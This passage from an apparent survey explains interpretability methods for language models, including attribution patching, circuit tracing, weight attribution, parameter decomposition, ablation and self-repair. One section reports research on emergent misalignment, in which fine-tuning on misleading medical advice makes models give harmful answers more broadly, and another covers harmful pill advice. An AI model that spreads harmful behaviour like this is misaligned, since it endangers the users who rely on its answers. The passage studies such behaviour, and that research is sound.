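The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang tried. The exception was Pythia-410M on the names task, where the patch was too large for a single step and the correction overshot.

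The results on facts are harder to explain. Both the five-step correction and one-at-a-time integration should approach zero error as the number of steps grows. On Gemma-2-2B, they agree closely with each other, but both have an error of about 41% relative to the measured effects. Since both methods account for curvature, it probably isn't the cause of their shared error. The measured patches and the gradients may have corresponded to slightly different changes.

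Attribution patching can rank components mostly correctly even when its scores have large errors. On the same Gemma task, it ranked the heads similarly to activation patching, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.72. For Pythia-410M, the correlation was as low as 0.35. Attribution patching can also rank individual components much too low. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

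The method's main weakness is its cost. Zhang and Wang describe the correction as one additional backward pass, but each component needs its own.

| Method | Passes to score N components on one pair of prompts, after recording both runs |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 backward |
| Relevance propagation | 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, all components moved together | n backward |
| Integrated gradients, one component at a time | n × N backward |
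| Second-order correction with K steps | 2K × N backward |
| Activation patching | N forward |

Measuring a head's effect exactly by patching it takes less compute than correcting the estimate of that effect, because a forward pass takes less compute than a backward pass. Zhang and Wang had to patch the heads anyway to measure the errors in the estimates. The reliability score requires the same second derivative as the correction, so it has the same drawback.

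### Learning from a few exact measurements

In October 2026 the same two researchers and a colleague published a method that uses its compute on patches instead. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe that many components' attribution patching errors on a prompt have the same sign, and that a component's error on one prompt tends to recur on others of the same kind.

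To use the first pattern, the program estimates the effects of all the neurons in a layer and patches a small sample of them, drawn evenly from those with large and small estimates. It adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every neuron it has not patched. It uses the rest of its 256 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates, which makes their scores exact.

On Gemma-2-9B, the correction lowered the average error by 17% on names, 26% on facts and 20% on grammar, compared with spending the same time patching only the largest estimates. The remaining errors were 0.7% to 1.2% of the total size of the effects. On two larger models, the larger with 32 billion parameters, the reductions were 11% to 24%. The sample has to be representative, since using the errors of the neurons with the largest scores to correct the rest made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

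Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction improves thousands of small scores but hardly changes which neurons mattered most. The time it saves also varies. On names, reaching an error of 1% took 2.1 seconds per layer with the correction and 16.4 without it, but on grammar, patching just the 32 largest estimates reached 1% in 0.4 seconds.

The second pattern matters for averages over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured each head's typical error on a few calibration prompts and added it to the head's average score on new ones. This cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on facts. It did not clearly help on grammar, and it raised the error on names by 52% in one of the two models. An investigator needs further exact measurements before assuming that a correction learned on one task is safe on another.

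### Attribution graphs

These methods all produce a list of components with scores. An attribution graph also shows how the components influenced one another on a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how to build one in stages.

The first step is to train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks (MLP layers). The transcoder consists of features, and its training penalises inaccurate imitation and too much feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Each feature takes its input from the running vector at one layer and can help imitate that layer's block and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

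Substituting the transcoder for the blocks gives a replacement model that is not very accurate. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate version for each prompt. They add error terms equal to the difference between each block's true output and the transcoder's output, and they hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values recorded in the original run. This version reproduces the original run exactly.

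With these values fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later feature's input is linear. A link's score is the first feature's activation times the combined weight of all the routes to the second feature that do not pass through another feature. A backward pass from the second feature gives the scores of all its incoming links, which add up to its input.

The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so the next stage is to prune it. The program ignores the signs of the links and scales those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of scaled links, A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of three-step paths, and so on. The sum A + A² + A³ + … equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix, and gives every node's influence on the output along all paths. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten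 times smaller and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then examine the remaining features, label them, and group similar ones by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to a prompt that requires Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answered "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also showed a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

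The last stage is to test the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

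Effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects before that layer match the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first. One layer after a disturbance, the replacement model's responses were similar to the original model's, but the differences grew rapidly with depth.

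The error terms show how much of the computation remains unexplained. For one example graph, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80, meaning that about 20% of the input to the important nodes came from error terms. (This differs from the completeness property of integrated gradients.) When influence was traced all the way back, only 61% of it began at the words of the prompt and the other 39% at error terms, which have no incoming links. For a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

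Fixing the attention weights also hides part of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to show which feature interactions produce the attention weights.

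Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their published examples as successes. Other researchers can make their own graphs with the library released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The case reports include company investigations that rely on these methods.

### Graphs built from neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and the transcoder's errors leave gaps in the graph. Arora and colleagues avoid both problems by using the model's own neurons as nodes and scoring the links between them with RelP. Most earlier researchers had rejected neurons because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things and a behaviour seemed to involve too many of them.

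Arora and colleagues argue that the second objection came partly from measuring the wrong quantity. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the block's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. With RelP, neurons then did as well as sparse autoencoder features. This evidence comes from four simple kinds of grammatical sentence and concerns how few units are enough, not whether a person can understand them. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features substantially easier to interpret than neurons.

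A graph of neurons therefore needs good labels, and *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the labelling. The system uses gradients to calculate how much of each neuron's activation came from each word of the prompt, and how much the neuron added to each likely next token. It groups neurons that are similar on both sets of numbers. One language model then describes each group, and another predicts the numbers from the description alone. A description scores higher when the predictions correlate better with the true numbers.

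People had assembled eight groups of neurons for the Dallas prompt. The system's descriptions of what activated these neurons scored 0.774 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.779. For descriptions of the neurons' effects on the output, the system scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The comparison is biased towards the system, because each of its scores is the best of 20 attempts and a language model does the judging.

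The groups' effects mostly matched their labels. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a group labelled as promoting the first token of a capital city made "Texas" the model's top answer.

Arora and colleagues also examined a prompt that sometimes gets the same model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of responses. Silencing a group that responded to the word "pills" and steered the model towards safety raised that rate to 88%, although 21% of the responses were then incoherent.

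Two other groups show why the last stage of testing is necessary. Silencing either one stopped the harmful advice completely, although both had appeared to protect against it. Across variants of the prompt, the higher these groups scored, the less often the model gave harmful advice.

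## Gradients with respect to parameters, and attribution to weights

Unlike activations, which the network recomputes on every run, weights stay the same until someone changes them. An engineer who wants to correct a model permanently therefore needs to know which weights an output depended on. Gradients with respect to weights are easy to obtain because training software already computes them to adjust the weights.

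Suppose a weight w multiplies an activation a, and the network adds the result to a later unit z. The chain rule gives

gradient for w = a × (gradient for z)

The gradient is therefore large if a is large and the output is sensitive to z, whatever the value of w. Like the gradient for an activation, it measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so a connection with a weight of zero can have a large gradient. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so the gradient for a weight adds up its effects at all positions, and opposite effects can cancel.

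The gradient also depends on how the network divides a multiplication between two weights. In the five-component network, D is 1 × x and E is 1 × D. If we double the first weight and halve the second, E stays the same for every x, but the gradient for the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5. Multiplying the gradient by the weight removes this dependence, since 1 × 1 and 0.5 × 2 are both 1.

This product, gradient times parameter, estimates the effect of deleting a weight. If g₁, g₂, … are the gradients for a group of weights θ₁, θ₂, …, setting the whole group to zero lowers the output by about

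g₁θ₁ + g₂θ₂ + …

Multiplying a weight by its gradient gives the same kind of linear estimate as attribution patching with a baseline of zero. The sum of these products over all the weights leaving a neuron equals the neuron's gradient times its activation, summed over token positions. The two sums are equal because deleting those weights has the same effect as holding the neuron at zero.

The table applies the estimate to the five-component network at x = 1.

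| Weight | Value | Gradient of y | Gradient × weight | True drop in y after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On x, inside A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On x, inside B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On C, in the output | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| On x, inside D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On D, inside E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On E, in the output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A's and B's weights together | – | – | 0 | 3 |

The weight inside A has a gradient of 0 even though A is active, so this estimate misses the redundancy between A and B, just as attribution patching did. Scores along a path also can't be summed. The three weights on the route through D and E each score 1 for the same unit of output, because removing any one of them removes that unit.

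Gradient times parameter fails badly at explaining a network's average error on its training data. Training tends to stop where the gradient of that error is close to zero, so almost every weight scores close to zero, including those the network can't do without. If the error is (w − 2)², for example, training moves w to 2, where the gradient is 0, but deleting w by setting it to 0 raises the error to 4. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion accounts for this increase. A single logit difference is less affected, because training doesn't push its gradient toward zero in the same way.

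Zero is also an odd baseline for some weights. The learned gains in a normalisation step usually start training at 1, and setting them to 0 blocks everything that passes through them. It often makes more sense to compare a weight with the value it had before training or in an earlier version of the model.

### Scores along the training path

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) follows every weight from the untrained network to its final value. It applies integrated gradients to each training step, so a weight's score for that step is the change in its value times its average gradient along the way. The scores for all weights and steps add up to the difference between the outputs of the untrained and trained networks.

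The distance each weight moved can then be divided among the training examples. AdamW, a common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into training steps), moves a weight by a weighted sum of recent examples' gradients, divided by a running measure of gradient size. It also shrinks each weight slightly at every step, which is known as weight decay. Substituting this rule into the sum gives

trained output = untrained output − Σ tᵢ(s) × eᵢ(s, k) − weight-decay terms

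Here tᵢ(s) is the average gradient of the output with respect to weight i during step s, and eᵢ(s, k) is the amount that training example k subtracted from weight i in that step. Each product tᵢ(s)eᵢ(s, k) is an influence score for one weight, one step and one example. To score a layer, the investigator adds up the scores of its weights over all steps and examples.

This formula expresses the network as a kernel machine, which makes a prediction by comparing a new input with every training example and adding up the results. A training example has a large effect on the prediction if it and the new input both have large gradients for the same weights. Bell and colleagues derived an exact version in 2023, and Eichin and colleagues extended it to AdamW, including small batches and changing learning rates.

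The formula is exact, but a computer has to approximate the average gradient within each step. Eichin and colleagues tested this on three small networks. With 100 points per step, the reconstructed outputs matched every classification the networks made. With 10 points, they matched over 99% of the decisions made by two image classifiers, but only 74.8% of those made by a transformer trained on arithmetic.

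Even exact scores don't show which weights the finished network needs. Suppose the five-component network begins training with the weights inside A and B at 0 and all its other weights at their final values. If A's and B's weights rise to 2 together, each gets a score of 1.5. If A's weight rises first, it gets the full 3 and B's gets 0, because C has already reached its maximum when B's weight starts to grow. The finished networks are identical in both cases, but the scores differ because they depend on how training went. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the method to give causal explanations.

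The scores may still help identify which weights can be removed. Eichin and colleagues used them to rank the weights of a small image classifier, then deleted between 70% and 99% of the weights, leaving the output layer intact. The pruned network was about as accurate as one pruned by an established method that removes small weights and retrains the network after each round. Its outputs were also closer to the original network's, but that comparison favours the method that doesn't retrain, because retraining tends to move outputs away from the original's. A comparison with gradient times parameter, which needs only the finished network, would better show whether following the training path is worth the extra work.

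Eichin and colleagues also used the scores to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Their transformer learned addition modulo 113, where 112 + 3 gives 2. It answered nearly all the training examples correctly by about step 800 but reached 100% on new ones only at step 1,939. During memorisation, the decoder at the output end had the largest influence. The influence of the attention and feed-forward layers peaked next, and in the last phase the input embedding and the decoder had the most influence. Eichin and colleagues infer that the middle layers learned a general way to represent the numbers and the outer layers then adapted to it.

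They tested this by copying the trained attention layer and first feed-forward layer into a network whose other weights were random. The new network began answering unseen examples correctly within 200 training steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Copying only the attention layer had the same effect. These copying experiments are better evidence than the influence scores because they show what the middle layers can do in a network with a different training history.

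For a language model, the main obstacle is storing the training path. EuroLLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters, trained for more than 60,000 steps. At four bytes per weight, one copy takes about 7 gigabytes, so saving 60,000 copies would take over 400 terabytes, and the method also needs the optimiser's running averages. But in the smallest image classifier, Eichin and colleagues could leave out nearly half the steps and still reconstruct the predictions accurately.

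Eichin and colleagues studied the first phase of EuroLLM's training, for which only 37 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) were available. At each checkpoint, they simulated a single training step on a new batch of text, measured the change in the model's prediction error on another batch, and gave each part of the model a score for its share of that change. The error fell by 0.0006 on average, and the scores reproduced the change to within about 0.01%. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the improvement until around step 60,000, and attention layers became more important afterwards.

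This result shows what the model was learning at 37 checkpoints. The scores don't add up to the finished model's output because they leave out everything that happened between those checkpoints. Explaining why EuroLLM gave a particular answer would require far more of the training path.

### Attribution between two checkpoints

If a behaviour appeared after an update, comparing two checkpoints may be enough to explain it. *Position* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators should explain such a change by comparing the model before and after it. The paper imagines a medical chatbot that recommends urgent help in 90% of emergencies before a change and 20% after it. An analysis of the later version alone might show that it gives weight to words such as "mild", but the earlier version may have done the same, in which case this would not explain the change.

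The comparison can use the weights directly. Let each group of weights have a setting α between 0 and 1, and compute its value as

old value + α × (new value − old value)

Setting every α to 0 gives the old model, and setting every α to 1 gives the new one. The score that takes the least compute for a group is the gradient times the difference between the group's new and old values, which needs a single backward pass. However, this score has the usual weaknesses of a linear approximation and does not account for which other groups have changed.

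*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the scores instead. All groups start with a score of 0. At each step, the program draws a random budget k and converts the scores into values of α that sum to k, with higher values for higher scores. It then runs the partly updated model, measures the error on the task, and uses the gradient of that error to adjust the scores. Varying the budget produces a single ranking that works for both small and large selections. The same procedure can rank activations, using values from two prompts instead of two checkpoints.

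Arora and colleagues prove that the first adjustment to the scores is a form of gradient times difference. Later adjustments can correct it, because the program keeps running models in which many groups have changed together.

In one experiment, Arora and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model trained on misleading medical advice may start giving harmful answers to ordinary questions. They fine-tuned models on such advice and on several harmless equivalents. In one, they trained models to answer French prompts in German, then tested whether the models also answered English prompts in German. In others, they trained models to write in capitals, in British spelling or like a pirate.

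Each group was a row or column of a weight matrix, such as the weights leading into one neuron. The program learned which groups had to change for the model to do well on its fine-tuning data. Arora and colleagues then applied only the highest-ranked changes to the original model.

Applying 0.1% of the changes recovered nearly all of the improvement on held-out examples of the fine-tuning task. It recovered less of the improvement on the training examples, which suggests that much of the remaining change stored particular examples. Applying less than 1% of the changes restored the intended behaviour, but reproducing its spread to other prompts usually took more. In some cases, applying a selected subset of under 0.1% preserved the intended behaviour and almost eliminated the spread.

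This would be useful for repairing a model, but it didn't always work. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the harmful medical advice and the broader misalignment appeared together as Arora and colleagues added more changes. The two also seemed hard to separate when Gemma 2 9B learned to change its letter case.

The experiment doesn't establish that unwanted behaviour needs more weights than intended behaviour. The ranking came from the fine-tuning task, so it favoured weights useful for that task. A ranking trained on the unwanted behaviour might have found an equally small set for it. The experiment also tests whether a few changes are sufficient in the old model. Testing whether they are necessary would require undoing them in the new model while keeping the others.

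Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend placebo controls for this kind of comparison. An investigator could repeat the analysis on an update that didn't change the behaviour, to check that the method isn't simply picking out weights that change in any fine-tuning. Arora and colleagues used a random order of the groups as a control, which is weaker because even a ranking of generally important weights should beat it.

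A selection of weights can also have a lower error than the network it is supposed to explain. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce known connections between 128 inputs and 128 outputs. The signals had to pass through a layer of only 16 numbers, which also created unwanted connections. Keeping only the highest-ranked connections gave a lower error than keeping them all. Low error is therefore not enough to show that a selection describes the original computation, because the selection may have removed mistakes the original network makes.

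### Splitting weights into removable parts

So far the units have been single weights, rows or layers, but one computation may use small parts of many rows. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a version applied to a small language model.

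One method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder that makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix. Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations point in one direction and adds a vector in another direction to the output, scaled by that measurement.

A second network assigns each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength, but we can weaken one with an importance of 0 by any amount, or remove it, without changing the output much. During training, the program sets the strengths within the ranges that the importances permit, sometimes at random and sometimes by searching for the combination that changes the output most. It adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to keep the output close to the original while using as few subcomponents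 as possible.

Testing every kind of combination matters because two effects can cancel. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would pass as unimportant in a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, so both count as important under the stricter test.

The stricter test also detects the redundancy in the five-component network. If A and B both had an importance of 0, the program could remove both, and C would fall to 0. An importance of 1 for A and 0 for B would pass, however, because A alone keeps C at its ceiling. Since training rewards using fewer parts, it may give a high importance to only one of the two, and nothing in the network determines which.

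Braun and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They made 38,912 subcomponents available for its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, and the decomposition used 9,972 of them. On average, about 205 were important at any one token. When they made up to four times as many subcomponents available, the decomposition still used about the same number. Transcoders, by contrast, divide their features more finely as they grow, so the number of features they find depends more on the investigator's settings.

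The subcomponents also span attention heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing their interaction destroyed this attention in every head where it was substantial. Scoring the heads separately would have divided this single mechanism among several of them.

To judge how much of the model the decomposition captures, Braun and colleagues measured its prediction error under different removals. They also calculated how much of its training compute the original model had used when it first reached the same error.

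| What stays in the model | Prediction error | Share of training compute with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths within the permitted ranges | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase from 2.71 to 3.02 is enough to return the model to its performance at an early stage of training. Much of what it learned later must therefore depend on subcomponents that the decomposition marked as unimportant at the time.

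Deliberately harmful removals do far more damage. Braun and colleagues searched for the worst permitted combination of removals and measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original's, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because a search can add up tiny, accidental effects from many unused parts. That is reasonable, but nobody yet knows how much robustness is enough.

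The same issue affects explanations of single outputs. Given "The princess lost", the model assigned "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues found 150 subcomponents needed for this prediction. The two strongest routes made sense. One carried information about gender from "princess" through the last attention layer, and the other began at "lost" and favoured a pronoun. Removing one attention subcomponent from the first route made "his" the most likely next word.

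When they only required the prediction to hold with everything else removed, six subcomponents were enough. These followed almost the same two routes and raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. But when the worst combination of other subcomponents was switched back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six can produce "her" on their own, but they are not the complete explanation, because other parts of the full model have to suppress competing predictions.

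With all 150, the same kind of search lowered the probability only to 0.443. The larger graph is a much better account of the computation, though still incomplete. Its links are less certain than its list of parts, because Braun and colleagues scored the links with gradients, which saturated attention heads can distort.

Editing a part is the most direct test of whether the parts are useful. Braun and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this edit with fine-tuning a small addition to the same matrix. Fine-tuning on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, fine-tuning did better on both measures. They had picked emoticons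 because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so other behaviours may be harder to edit by hand.

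## Experiments that remove or replace parts of the network

To find out what would happen if a component were different, an investigator has to change it, run the network again and compare the outputs. Recordings and gradients can only estimate the effect. The measured effect depends on what replaces the component's activation and on how the rest of the network responds.

### Removing a component

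Ablation overwrites a component's activation or weights to stop the component from doing its usual work. Later layers still need an input, so the investigator has to supply a replacement value. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many texts. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another text, often one chosen at random. Results vary a lot with the text chosen, so investigators usually average them over several texts.

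Removing a component has side effects whether its output is replaced with zeros, its mean or a value resampled from another input. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared the three methods on an attention head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest. Removing the head usually inflated all the logits by lowering the normalisation divisor. This happened on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

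Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the three kinds of ablation on a common scale. They use pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. Suppose a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m. Replacing a with the value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's value. At a dose of 0, the neuron has the same value for both statements.

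For example, suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron twice as far towards "false" as the false statement would. If the neuron's average over many texts is 2.5, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5 and leaves half the signal. Resampling from another true statement, where the activation is 2.8, gives a dose of 0.8 and removes very little. The same neuron could therefore look crucial or unimportant depending on the replacement.

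### Patching between two runs

Activation patching runs the network on the actual prompt and on a second, baseline prompt that the investigator chooses, then copies a component's value from one run into the other. Noising copies the baseline value into the actual run. If the output changes, the component was necessary. Denoising copies the actual value into the baseline run. If this restores the original output, the component was sufficient.

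The two directions give different results for the five-component network. Setting A to 0 in the actual run leaves y at 4, because B keeps C at its ceiling. Setting A to 2 in the baseline run raises y from 0 to 3. A is therefore sufficient but not necessary for C's share of the output, and so is B. D scores 1 in both directions. Denoising detects the redundancy that noising misses, but it counts the same 3 for both A and B, so the scores of A, B and D add up to 7 instead of 4.

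Denoising can also succeed without identifying every component involved. Restoring just C and E brings y back to 4 while A, B and D stay at baseline. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the restored components as a cross-section of the circuit (the set of components that produces the behaviour). They carry all the information needed to restore the output, but that information can come from earlier components.

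The tokens in the two runs must also line up. Nadaf's library patches between a preferred response and a rejected one, and when their lengths differ, it copies activations only at positions that both have. Position 40 might still be a verb in one response and a comma in the other. This mismatch might be one reason why patching Skywork's early blocks had such large effects. Prompts that differ in a single word, such as the name of a landmark, mostly avoid the problem.

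*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for a pattern of results across several tests, because any single test can mislead. The evidence for a circuit is strong if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Patching unrelated activations is a useful control.

### Patching a single connection

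Patching a component changes the input of every later component that uses its output. To find out which of those later components matter, an investigator can patch one connection at a time. In a transformer, a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the investigator can replace one term of that sum with its baseline value and leave every other component's input unchanged.

Even a small model has many connections. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts about 32,000 in the small GPT-2, treating each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. Khadka trained a reinforcement-learning agent to remove connections in batches until only a small circuit remained. Every connection outside the circuit carried its activation from a second prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour. The circuit's faithfulness was

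1 − KL / KL_cut

Here KL is the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, and KL_cut is that divergence when every connection is cut. A score of 1 means the predictions are identical.

After training on 12 behaviours, the agent produced circuits for seven new ones. For sentences like "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he", the agent's circuit had 628 connections and a faithfulness of 0.997. A little further training reduced it to 390 connections with almost the same faithfulness. For a simple syllogism, the same extra training cut the circuit from 1,175 connections to 290 and raised its faithfulness from 0.826 to 0.920. Khadka acknowledges that a separate search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits and uses less computation.

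High faithfulness shows that a circuit is sufficient. To test for necessity, Khadka removed each circuit from the full model, and the behaviour disappeared. Random sets of the same number of connections did not reproduce the behaviour. But removing hundreds of connections together can't show that each was needed. The agent also chose from only the 3,000 connections with the highest gradient-based scores, so it could not recover relevant connections with lower scores.

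### Self-repair

When an investigator removes a component, later components may compensate for the loss. Wang and colleagues noticed this in GPT-2 small while studying how it completes a sentence with the name "Alice". After they removed the heads that copy the name to the output, other heads began copying it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the effect of removing layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. For most layers, removal lowered the leading token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected a drop at least that large, because removal also disrupts later layers. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it by less. In the middle layers, these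 two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused this behaviour. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the other parts could learn to compensate. But McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would have a similar effect.

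Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

For many later attention heads, the rest of the network compensated when the head was removed. This self-repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

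Some of it came from normalisation, without any later component having to respond. If S is the divisor before removal and S′ the divisor after it, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

If the original logit is 15 and the ratio is 1.02, the first term is 0.3, which offsets most of the loss from a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

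Another source of self-repair is neurons that partly cancel the removed head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, one neuron made up for at least 10% of a particular head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of tokens. Attention heads can have the same effect. In the "Alice" task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally suppress the name being copied.

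Removing a single component can understate its importance, depending on how the rest of the network compensates. Suppose a head contributes 1 to the output, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.3. If a neuron was already cancelling the other 0.7, then 0.3 correctly measures the head's net effect. But if another head supplied the missing 0.7 only after the removal, 0.3 understates what the first head did in the original run. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility in that case belongs to the component that acted or to the one that would have replaced it.

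Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited harm when the aim is to find the main components of a circuit. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so they stay near the top of the ranking even if their scores are too low. The ranking is less reliable for borderline components.

### Backups and counterweights

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether later components start compensating only after a removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as dormant backups. On the "Alice" task, the small GPT-2's logit for the correct name is 2.57 higher than its logit for the other name. Removing the three main heads that copy the name lowers this difference by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined.

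To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head twice, once with the main heads working and once without them. They rank heads by how much larger the effect is without the main heads. In the five-component network, removing B has no effect while A is working but has an effect of 3 after A is removed. Removing an irrelevant component has no effect either time. Gong and colleagues prove that a component's activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact network aren't always enough to tell whether it is a backup or irrelevant.

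The method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing three other heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%. The growth was therefore a response to losing the particular heads removed in the first test, rather than to damage in general.

The investigator has to choose which components the method removes first. Single removals would give A a score of 0, and so no reason to start with it. Denoising gives A a score of 3, so the investigator could start with A.

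Ahmad and colleagues instead argue that the compensation is present before the removal. They studied four chat models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose on these core neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later units (neurons and similar directions) supported the correct answer. For 68 of the units, the relationship was close to a straight line:

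contribution = constant + γ × λ

γ was negative for 52 of these, so they supported the correct answer more as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. One in Gemma opposed the correct answer by 2.1 in the intact model and supported it by up to 3.9 as the dose fell. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses to within about 9% of each unit's range.

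They conclude that ablation doesn't switch these units on. Each has a fixed slope, and changing the core's signal only moves it along its line. In the five-component network, by contrast, B's contribution stays at 0 as A falls from 2 to 1, then rises to 3 as A falls from 1 to 0. Removing A completely would not distinguish this from a straight line, but testing intermediate values of A would.

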